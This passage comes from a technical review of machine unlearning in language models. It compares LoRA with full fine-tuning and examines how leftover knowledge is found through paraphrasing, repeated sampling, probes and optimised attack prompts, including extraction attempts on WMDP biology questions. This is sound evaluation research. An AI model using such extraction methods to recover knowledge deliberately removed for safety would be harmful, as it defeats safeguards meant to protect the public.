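Xiao and colleagues left full fine-tuning out of ReGLU's tests because Cha and colleagues had found that LoRA does at least as well. Cha and colleagues had tested this by making GPT-Neo models forget 32 memorised passages, using either full fine-tuning or rank-16 adapters. The table averages results over five sets of passages. Reasoning is the average accuracy on nine classification tasks, and dialogue is the average word overlap with reference replies on four conversation datasets. Lower perplexity is better.

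| Model | Method | Epochs | Reasoning | Dialogue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | Original model | – | 43.4 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| 125M | Full fine-tuning, GD | 4.6 | 42.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| 125M | Full fine-tuning, IHL | 17.2 | 42.3 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| 125M | LoRA, IHL | 11.4 | 41.9 | 6.0 | 32.9 |
| 125M | LoRA, IHL + FILA | 6.0 | 42.2 | 10.1 | 24.0 |
| 1.3B | Original model | – | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
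| 1.3B | Full fine-tuning, GD | 12.8 | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| 1.3B | Full fine-tuning, IHL | 7.6 | 48.4 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 1.3B | LoRA, IHL | 20.0 | 47.1 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| 1.3B | LoRA, IHL + FILA | 13.0 | 48.3 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| 2.7B | Original model | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| 2.7B | Full fine-tuning, GD | 8.0 | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| 2.7B | Full fine-tuning, IHL | 6.6 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.7B | LoRA, IHL | 17.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
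| 2.7B | LoRA, IHL + FILA | 10.3 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

With IHL, full fine-tuning beats the best LoRA version on every score at every model size. The margins in reasoning and dialogue are tiny on the two smaller models, but both are 2.2 points on the largest. The gap is larger in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. On the 2.7B model, LoRA with FILA raised that loss by ln(16.0/10.4) = 0.43, while full fine-tuning raised it by 0.03.

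LoRA beats full fine-tuning only when it also uses a different loss. On the smallest model, IHL with FILA does much better than full fine-tuning with GD in dialogue and perplexity. Most of that improvement comes from IHL, since full fine-tuning with IHL does better still. On the larger models, full fine-tuning with GD has higher reasoning and dialogue scores, and LoRA is better only in perplexity on the 2.7B model. Even that advantage is doubtful, because the paper reports the same perplexity, 17.9, for plain gradient ascent on that model, which may be a copying error.

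Cha and colleagues reasonably call their method competitive with full fine-tuning, though it doesn't fully match it. On the 2.7B model, it trains about 18 million weights, 0.7% of the total, and loses about two points of reasoning accuracy. That loss is worth accepting for a developer who is short of memory.

Each run stops at the first epoch that meets the forgetting target, which strengthens the comparison because the methods end at similar levels of forgetting. On the 2.7B model, full fine-tuning with IHL still predicted 29.3% of the passages' tokens correctly, and LoRA with FILA predicted 28.5%. However, every run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which weakens the comparison because that value is typical for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning. Tuning the learning rate might therefore have widened the gap.

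The comparison also mixes the effect of rank with the effect of which matrices were trained. Full fine-tuning changed every layer, while the adapters covered only the query, value and feed-forward matrices. That matters because feed-forward adapters produced forgetting far more reliably than attention adapters in Cha and colleagues' placement test. The number of trained weights is unlikely to explain that result, since at rank 32 on the 125M model, feed-forward adapters have only about a quarter more weights per block than adapters on all four attention matrices (about 246,000 versus 197,000). Fully training only the adapted matrices would have separated the two effects.

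### More utility, less forgetting

Yuan and colleagues compared low-rank unlearning with full fine-tuning on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, using rank-8 adapters and nine combinations of forget and retain losses. Their utility score is a harmonic mean like TOFU's, with added measures of repetition, similarity to the original model's answers and factual correctness. Forget efficacy is one minus the average of five scores for how much of the true answers remains. Higher is better for both measures.

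The table covers five of the nine combinations and lists utility before forget efficacy. IDK is the "I don't know" loss. Answer preservation (AP) is a retain loss that makes the right answer to a retained question more likely than a refusal. Maximum entropy (ME) pushes the model towards giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability on forget-set text. The other four combinations use the ordinary retain loss.

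| Loss | 1% set, full | 1% set, LoRA | 5% set, full | 5% set, LoRA | 10% set, full | 10% set, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.91 |
| NPO | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
| IDK | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.26 | 0.06 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.71 |
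| IDK + AP | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| ME | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.89 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserves utility better than full fine-tuning and may in some cases slightly reduce forgetting. The reduction was large for IDK on the 5% set, where forget efficacy fell from 0.80 to 0.26, and the LoRA model kept its utility mainly because it had forgotten very little.

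Across all nine combinations and three forget sets, LoRA never did better than full fine-tuning on both scores. In 15 of the 27 comparisons, it had higher utility but forgot less. In seven, it forgot more but had lower utility. In the other five, it was worse on both, though both differences were below 0.01 in two of these. These results can't show which approach is better, because the two runs in each pair stopped at different points on the trade-off between forgetting and damage.

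LoRA's large gains in utility mostly come from cases where full fine-tuning left the model nearly useless. In nine of the 15 comparisons that LoRA won on utility, the fully fine-tuned model scored below 0.06. But Yuan and colleagues used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, while they tried four for LoRA and reported the one with the best balance. A lower rate for full fine-tuning might have prevented some of these failures.

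With AP or ME, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning collapses, and their utility scores are within 0.03 of each other. The choice of loss therefore matters more here than the choice between the two methods.

### Forgetting real people

Yuan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on Llama-3-8B, making it forget 20 real people. This time they also tuned the settings for full fine-tuning with most losses, choosing among three learning rates and two training lengths. In the table, general skills are the average score on five benchmarks, where the original model averaged 56.6%, and utility is measured on questions about other people.

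| Loss | General skills, full | General skills, LoRA | Utility, full | Utility, LoRA | Forget efficacy, full | Forget efficacy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 36.8% | 47.1% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| NPO | 39.1% | 45.5% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| IDK | 49.3% | 55.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| IDK + AP | 49.9% | 55.6% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ME | 52.9% | 53.9% | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

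The best evidence for LoRA is that it kept more general skill than full fine-tuning in eight of the nine combinations, usually with little difference in forgetting. With GD, for example, full fine-tuning cut accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from 76% to 27%, while LoRA kept it at 70%. LoRA had no such consistent advantage on questions about other people, which are much closer to the forget set, so it seems to protect general skills better than related facts.

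The exception was gradient ascent with a retain term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original's. With this method, LoRA reduced GSM8K accuracy to 1.3%, so a low rank doesn't always prevent severe damage.

A control adapter, apparently trained with only the retain loss, lowered utility from 0.61 to 0.48, close to the 0.46 for LoRA with ME. Much of the utility loss that seems to come from forgetting may instead come from training on the retain examples. A full fine-tuning run with only the retain loss would show whether this is also true of full fine-tuning.

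### The comparison inside BLADE

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) treats LoRA as a safeguard against damage. Each round takes three training steps on the retain set and then one forgetting step. The forgetting step makes the model less certain about each forget-set token until the uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum. The weight on the retain loss rises quickly if that loss exceeds a set budget and falls back slowly afterwards.

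The paper's ablation on the Harry Potter half of MUSE compares a version that trains all the weights of Llama-2-7B with the standard rank-16 LoRA version and two other LoRA variants. The scores are the share of knowledge or text that the model still reproduces.

| Model | Forgotten questions | Word-for-word text | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.303 | 0.145 | 0.687 |
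| BLADE with LoRA | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 |
| BLADE with full fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 |
| BLADE with LoRA, no retain constraint | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| BLADE with LoRA, gradient ascent as forget loss | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.060 |

Full fine-tuning removes more of the targeted knowledge but loses over half of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues credit the low-rank limit with preventing this loss. That is plausible, but they tested only one random seed. They also changed one component at a time, so the full fine-tuning version seems to have used the settings chosen for LoRA. Its forgetting steps started at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the rate for several of the paper's full fine-tuning baselines. BLADE can rescale this rate once during training, which may have corrected part of the mismatch.

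Both versions also forgot more than the reference model, which still answers 30% of the forgotten questions because the retained text and general knowledge give it some of the answers. If deletion is the goal, the extra forgetting from full fine-tuning has no value here. A run that stopped earlier or used a lower learning rate might have kept much more.

The paper's main results combine LoRA with BLADE's other changes, so they can't isolate the effect of LoRA. PDU is a full fine-tuning method that also uses a different forget loss. On TOFU's 10% set, BLADE scored slightly higher than PDU on a Llama model with about one billion weights (0.803 to 0.797), but PDU scored higher on the three-billion-weight version (0.857 to 0.836).

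### Why a low rank can help or hurt

With plain gradient descent, it's possible to write down how LoRA alters an update. Let G be the loss gradient for the full weight matrix. Full fine-tuning changes that matrix by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. One step on the two adapter matrices instead changes their product by approximately

−η (GAᵀA + BBᵀG).

The first term keeps only the input directions that A responds to, and the second keeps only the output directions that B can produce. For example, if G = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], A = (0.1, 0) and B is still zero, full fine-tuning changes both diagonal entries by −η, while the adapter changes the first by −0.01η and leaves the second unchanged.

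Leaving the second entry unchanged avoids some damage if that entry matters for retained knowledge, but fails to remove the target facts if it matters for those. The low-rank limit applies equally in both cases, so Fisher-based and representation-guided methods try to choose which directions the adapter changes. A rank-16 adapter isn't limited to removing 16 facts, because it can change weights in many layers.

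The same example shows why the two approaches need separate learning rates. The adapter needs a rate 100 times higher to change the first entry as much as full fine-tuning does. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LoRA step as a projection of the full gradient onto a low-rank subspace, but AᵀA and BBᵀ usually change the gradient's size as well. Although the factor will differ in practice because most unlearning runs use the Adam optimiser, which rescales every step, there is still no reason to expect one rate to suit both.

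None of the comparisons tuned the two approaches equally.

| Comparison | Full fine-tuning rate | LoRA rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, GPT-Neo | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | First epoch that meets the forgetting target, or 20 epochs |
| Yuan and colleagues, TOFU | 10⁻⁵ | Best of four, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Five epochs |
| Yuan and colleagues, real people | Best of three for most losses, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Best of the same four | Three or five epochs for full fine-tuning, five for LoRA |
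| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, MUSE | 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the start | 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the start | When the forget loss levels off, or 250 steps |

Cha and colleagues trained Phi-1.5B on TOFU's 10% forget set at ranks 4 and 8 with everything else fixed. The higher rank gave the model more capacity to forget, but whether it also caused damage depended on the loss. With GD, raising the rank improved log forget quality from −8.6 to −5.3 but cut model utility from 0.36 to 0.22. With IHL and FILA, it improved log forget quality from −11.9 to −5.9, while utility fell only from 0.51 to 0.50.

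A low rank limits the number of directions in an update but not its size, and a very large change in a single direction can ruin a layer's output for every token. Both versions in the last two rows of the BLADE table had rank-16 adapters and still lost most of the knowledge they were meant to retain.

### What LoRA saves

*LUNE* trains adapters on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", with the ordinary training loss. Liu and colleagues claim that this is about as effective at unlearning as full fine-tuning and uses roughly a tenth of the resources. That figure could refer to any of several resources, which LoRA affects very differently. The table gives approximate values for Llama-2-7B with rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices in each block, assuming two bytes per number.

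| Resource | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 6.7 billion | 40 million |
| Memory for model weights | 13.5 GB | 13.6 GB |
| Memory for gradients and Adam's running averages | 40 GB | 0.24 GB |
| Arithmetic per token, in operations per model weight | 6 | 4 |
| Storage for the result | 13.5 GB | 0.08 GB, or 13.5 GB after merging |

Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA mainly saves memory. Training needs one gradient per trained weight, and Adam keeps two running averages for each. LoRA removes nearly all of this. The model still has to be in memory, and so do most of the activations, since each adapter needs its layer's input to compute its gradient. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' measurements on the MUSE novels, BLADE used 19.3 GB at its peak, compared with 39.5 to 79.2 GB for the baselines.

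Compute falls much less, by about a third per training step. Full fine-tuning takes about two operations per weight for the forward pass, two to carry the gradient back through the layers and two to compute each weight's own gradient. LoRA skips most of the last part. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the forward and backward passes through the frozen model still account for most of the compute in each step. Their estimate of the total saving compares adapters trained on a small set of false answers with full fine-tuning on the whole dataset for more epochs, so part of the saving comes from training on less data for fewer epochs, which full fine-tuning could also do.

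LoRA can lose its compute savings if it needs more epochs than full fine-tuning. The next table shows the number of epochs multiplied by the operations per weight for the GPT-Neo runs with IHL.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA + FILA |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.2 × 6 = 103 | 6.0 × 4 = 24 |
| 1.3B | 7.6 × 6 = 46 | 13.0 × 4 = 52 |
| 2.7B | 6.6 × 6 = 40 | 10.3 × 4 = 41 |

LoRA saves about three quarters of the compute on the smallest model and none on the other two, even before counting the compute for FILA's importance map. Cha and colleagues plotted compute against performance only for the smallest model. These savings are rough estimates that leave out attention and other overheads, but they cast doubt on any general claim that LoRA makes unlearning faster.

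BLADE also takes longer despite its low memory use. It ran for 112 minutes on the MUSE novels, compared with 22 to 96 minutes for the baselines. Most of the extra time probably comes from the three retain steps before each forgetting step.

The storage saving depends on keeping the original model, which still contains the knowledge to be erased. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both count it as an advantage that a developer can recover the original model by switching the adapters off, but this also restores the erased knowledge. Yuan and colleagues warn that methods that preserve the original weights may still raise privacy concerns. A developer can avoid this by merging the adapter and deleting the original, but the merged model takes up as much space as a fully fine-tuned one.

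### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would use the same loss and data to compare LoRA with full training of the matrices it adapts and with full fine-tuning of the whole model. This would separate the effect of rank from the effect of which matrices are trained. Testing LoRA on those same matrices at several ranks, for example 4, 16, 64 and 256, would show whether it approaches full fine-tuning as the rank increases.

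Each version needs its own search over learning rates and stopping points, with the same number of trials. The experimenters should choose settings on one set of questions and report scores on another. They should compare forgetting at the same utility, or plot the whole curve of forgetting against utility, because a single final score can make one approach look safer when it has only forgotten less. They should measure utility separately on distant skills and on close neighbours of the forget set, since LoRA protected only the distant skills consistently in the test on real people. Running at least five seeds per setting would show which differences are larger than chance.

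Testing a more recent model would also help. All the like-for-like comparisons here use models released between 2021 and 2024, and the gap in the GPT-Neo experiment was largest on the biggest model.

Finally, the test should measure residual recall, because the scores above come mostly from ordinary questions and probabilities. A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one with equal scores may still differ in how much unlearned knowledge returns after quantization or further training. Experimenters should merge the adapters into the base model before running those tests, so that both models have the same form.

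## What can be found in an unlearned model without changing its weights?

Benchmarks usually ask an unlearned model each question in one wording and score one answer or its probability. A model can pass such a test and still retain the information it was meant to forget. Testers can check for this without changing the weights by questioning the model more thoroughly or by examining its activations.

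### Other ways of asking

The simplest test is to rephrase the question. An output loss suppresses particular sentences, and the suppression may not extend to other wordings. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised some scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Conversely, Cho and colleagues' model had become less likely to produce a reworded answer but still gave the original one, so a tester needs to check both versions.

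Translating a question into another language tests whether the model can still give the unlearned fact in that language. Qiu and colleagues list the uneven effect of unlearning across languages as an open problem. A wrong answer in Swahili may only mean the model is weak in Swahili, so the tester should also ask about retained facts in the same language.

Multi-step questions ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact. For example, the TOFU author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, so a model that has forgotten his birthplace should have trouble naming the currency of the country where he was born. His surname suggests the country, though, and the retrained reference model could guess it too, so a correct answer counts as residual recall only if the reference does worse. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may retain the birthplace but be unable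 to name the currency. Asking directly for Kuwait's currency would resolve this. Each TOFU question covers a single attribute, so an ordinary TOFU score doesn't measure this kind of recall.

The answer format also matters, because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to recognise the right answer, while a free-answer test requires it to produce one. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested an unlearned model on WMDP's biology questions after adding an attack prompt. It got 53.9% right when they scored the letter it chose, but 26.3% when they scored the text of its answer. The paper describes the second test in two ways. 26.3% is about what guessing would give if the model was choosing among the four answer texts, but it would be substantial recall if the model had to write the answer unaided, since guessing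 would then get almost nothing right.

A multiple-choice score can also fall for reasons other than lost knowledge. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, examined a Zephyr-7B model that scored 26% on the biology questions after unlearning with NPO. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. Its near-chance score therefore reflected a general failure to answer and is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

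Attackers can also search for unusual prompts, such as role-play scenarios or optimised strings of tokens, that bring out answers ordinary questions don't.

### One answer or a hundred

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose each sampled answer to a question has a 2% chance of containing a fact the model was meant to unlearn. The greedy answer will normally omit the fact, so unlearning appears to have worked. But the chance that at least one of 100 independent samples contains it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Chat products usually sample their answers, and users can request new ones.

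Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. They draw 200 answers per question and average over every possible group of k, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing one group. For example, if one of four answers leaks, half of the pairs contain it, so leak@2 is 0.5. After unlearning with NPO, a model's single sampled answer gave an invented author's field as geology, but the most revealing of 128 answers gave the true field, leadership.

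The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU's 10% forget set, with no restriction on which tokens the model could sample. An answer counts as a leak if a language model trained to judge entailment decides that it implies the true answer, and each value is the share of questions with at least one leak. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
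|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| GD | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| IHL with FILA | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

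The retrained reference model was not trained on the authors in the questions, yet it "leaked" the answers to 62% of the questions within 128 samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is therefore too strong.

Lucky guesses can explain some apparent leaks. In a test on news articles, a retrained reference model was asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and one of its 64 answers was the correct 669. The judge's mistakes also add up as more answers are sampled. If it wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect answers, drawing 128 samples per question would produce a false leak on 72% of questions.

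GD and NPO still leak more than the reference. IHL with FILA, the low-rank method from Cha and colleagues, leaks less than the reference at every sample size tested. But its leakage rises by 12 points from 64 to 128 samples, compared with 6 for the reference, and at that pace it would overtake the reference by 256 samples. This steeper rise may be a sign of residual knowledge that surfaces only in rare answers.

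The averages also don't show how leaks are distributed across questions. If every question had the same 4.9% chance of leaking under IHL with FILA, 128 samples would expose 99.8% of the answers. The actual figure is 60%, so many questions must have a much lower chance than average. An average of 2% could mean a 2% risk on every question or a certain leak on one question in fifty. The difference matters to a developer because repeated sampling would quickly expose more answers in the first case but no more in the second. Publishing each question's chance of leaking would show which case applies.

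RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers during training and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. It nearly eliminates leaks, which is useful if the aim is to keep a secret. But it leaks far less than the reference, so it's a poor imitation of a model that never saw the data.

Leakage depends heavily on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At p = 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at a high temperature (a setting that evens out the probabilities). This is probably because the top token alone often has a probability above 0.2, so sampling almost always picks the most probable token. At p = 1, leakage rose with more samples even at a low temperature. A company can fix p in its own service, but anyone running a public model can choose it.

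Repeated sampling needs even more care with multiple-choice questions, because a model that picks among four options at random will choose the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that RMU's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP rose with the number of samples, k, but chance alone could explain that. Their free-answer test is better evidence. RMU's answers revealed almost nothing at low randomness but clearly leaked more with repeated sampling at high randomness.

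### Probes and layer readouts

A linear probe tests whether a representation h contains a particular piece of information. The tester freezes the model, collects labelled examples and trains only w and b in a small classifier that outputs "yes" when w·h + b is positive. A common metric is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

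A high score alone is weak evidence, because a probe can learn the fact from its own training labels. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any yes-or-no labels for 800 examples, even random ones, so the tester has to score it on new examples. Even new examples may not be enough if they involve the same people. Suppose a probe predicts whether an author writes historical fiction, and its training and test data contain different questions about Carmen Montenegro. The probe can learn to recognise her name, which would work even on a model with no information about her.

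Putting different authors in the two sets prevents this, but names and phrasing can still hint at the answer, so the tester should also train the same probe on the retrained reference. If the probe is right 80% of the time on the unlearned model and 78% on the reference, there is little evidence of residual knowledge. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe were right only 55% of the time on the reference.

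A layer readout needs no training, so it can't learn the fact itself. The model multiplies its final representation by an output matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The tester applies this matrix to an earlier layer's representation and checks which tokens rank highest. The readout can still miss the fact, because earlier layers may store information in directions that the output matrix doesn't pick up. Failed probes are also ambiguous. When Dorna and colleagues tried probing as a stress test, the probed models scored poorly on every metric and showed no clear pattern.

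Yamashita and colleagues used a layer readout to show that gradient ascent does little to change the number of tokens related to a forgotten person. It also weakened some of the features that mark a known person, but didn't activate those that mark an unknown one. The models stopped answering but still processed the name much as before.

This study has no reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. A partial substitute would be to run the readout on invented names and count the same tokens. If an invented name produced as many tokens related to Stephen King as his own name did, those tokens would not be evidence of what the model retains about him.

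### An audit in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to measure how much information survives unlearning. Their probes predict Y, whether a question belongs to the forget set. B is the original model's representation of the question and U is the unlearned model's. The information that each contains about Y splits into two parts:

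I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared,

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared.

The part unique to B is what unlearning removed, and the shared part is the residual. To estimate the shared part, Goel and colleagues train a probe on each model's final hidden layer and push the two probes to agree. Whatever the probes can still predict while agreeing counts as shared. Because this estimate is a lower bound, a high value is a warning that information remains, but a low value doesn't prove that it was removed.

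The table gives their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Measure | Gradient ascent | GD | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Removed, bits | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 | – |
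| Residual, bits | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Removed + residual | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 | – |

If half of the questions come from the forget set, 0.41 bits allows at most 86% accuracy in identifying them. The limit is 67% for 0.08 bits and 53%, close to chance, for 0.002 bits. The paper's main point is that gradient ascent easily passes the forget-quality test but still leaves a clear trace. The ranking was the same on Gemma and Qwen models.

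The absolute values are less reliable. By the first equation, the removed and residual parts must add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model and the questions. The total should therefore be the same in every column, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The main text doesn't explain the difference.

The label is also a problem, because one of the paper's worked examples uses a retain-set question as the "no" case. The original model learned the forget and retain sets in the same way, so for that model they should differ only in the authors' identities. The retrained reference learned only the retain set. A probe ought to detect that difference, so the reference should score higher than it does. Comparing the forget set with questions that neither model was trained on would be a cleaner test, since only the original learned the forget set.

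Even a perfect probe for membership wouldn't show that the facts survive. Ren and colleagues found that unlearning with GD and NPO moved forgotten questions away from all others, and a probe could detect that separation even in a model that had lost every answer. RMU sends all forget-set tokens towards one point, which should make them especially easy to detect, so its low residual is puzzling. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only membership and suggest that future audits test for specific sensitive attributes. Their tests also cover only English and knowledge added by fine-tuning.

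The audit has some practical support. Across models and methods, residual information correlated with the success of attacks that remove a direction from the activations (0.45 to 0.56) and of attacks that train the model further (0.60 to 0.71). A standard membership-inference score correlated less strongly in every case (0.24 to 0.51).

Goel and colleagues also use the two probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If they give a question forget-set probabilities p₁ and p₂, its risk score is

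½(p₁ + p₂)(1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

The score is 0.82 for a forgotten author with values of 0.92 and 0.85, and 0.12 for one with values of 0.95 and 0.17. Declining the high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered utility from 0.51 to 0.49. But p₁ comes from the original model, so the developer would have to keep that model, which still contains all the knowledge to be erased, and run it on every question.

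### Testing a method where it wasn't trained

Internal tests of representation-guided methods need to be independent of the methods' training. RMU trains activations at one block, so a measurement at that block will show success whenever the optimisation succeeds. ReGLU's orthogonality score and Yamashita and colleagues' feature counts have the same weakness. The token readout is more independent, though it is still taken at the last token of the name, where Yamashita and colleagues applied their training.

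A better test would probe layers and tokens that the loss didn't target, and would look for facts as well as membership. ReGLU adapts every block, so no layer is untouched, but a tester could still probe for birthplaces or genres, which the method never optimises for. For RMU, measuring a later layer isn't enough, because the damage at the chosen block carries forward. A probe at the final layer may therefore find nothing even if the blocks in between are intact.

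To check those blocks, a tester could copy the original model's activations into the unlearned model just after the trained block and see whether the answer returns. The copied activations might already contain the answer, so the tester must also copy them into the retrained reference as a control. If the reference also starts giving the answer, the activations supplied the fact. If only the unlearned model does, its later blocks still hold something that the reference lacks.

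### When the test supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about controls, arguing that some tests put information into the model and then count it as residual knowledge. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other authors. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have learned those answers in pretraining. It must have picked up patterns, such as names that suggest a country, or become better at the format. A rise in TOFU accuracy after an intervention therefore does not prove that a forgotten fact has come back.

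They make a similar argument about optimised prompts. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that answering 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers. But the attack in question optimised its prefix on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how the prefix could contain answers to the other 1,290 or so. It seems more likely that the prefix helps the model use the multiple-choice format.

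In their experiment, they overfitted a Llama model to the test questions, used seven of those questions to optimise a prefix on the overfitted model, and gave the prefix to the original Llama. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can raise the score of a model that has never undergone unlearning, but not whether the prefix passed on answers or only made existing knowledge easier to use. Testing the prefix on a model that lacks the knowledge would distinguish between these explanations.

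Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack can inject, report results in several answer formats, and treat strict memorisation tests as a demanding standard. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a much longer passage it was meant to forget, the passage must still be in the model, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't settle whether the passage is there.

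### Which metrics held up

Some metrics can fall sharply even when a model's response still contains the answer it was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was asked, after gradient ascent, in which language an invented author usually writes. The probability of the true answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20. The response was mostly the word "always" repeated, but it still contained the correct answer, "English". Word overlap can also be substantial when answers are wrong. Yuan and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.41 between the true answers and those of a retrained reference model, most of which were wrong.

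Dorna and colleagues tested 12 unlearning metrics. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B with the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and 30 without, and measured how well each metric distinguished the two groups. They call this faithfulness and score it as an AUROC. They then checked about 400 unlearned models to see whether each metric's result held after relearning and after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. The table shows seven of the 12 metrics.

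| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
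| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength and exact memorisation did best overall. Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text before them. Both metrics depend on which token ranks first, and quantization shifts probabilities slightly but seldom changes the top token, which probably explains why they are stable. Raw probabilities and losses change with every shift. The truth ratio divides one probability by another, so a shift that affects both largely cancels out.

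The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, which supports TOFU's forget quality and the ReGLU results that rely on it. But the faithfulness test compares models that learned the facts normally with models that never saw them. It leaves out models trained to hide facts they still have, which is the case that matters after unlearning. The relearning column comes closer to that case, and the truth ratio did worst of the seven metrics there. Reporting extraction strength alongside forget quality would be an easy way to improve ReGLU's evaluation, though the evidence for it comes from one small model and one benchmark.

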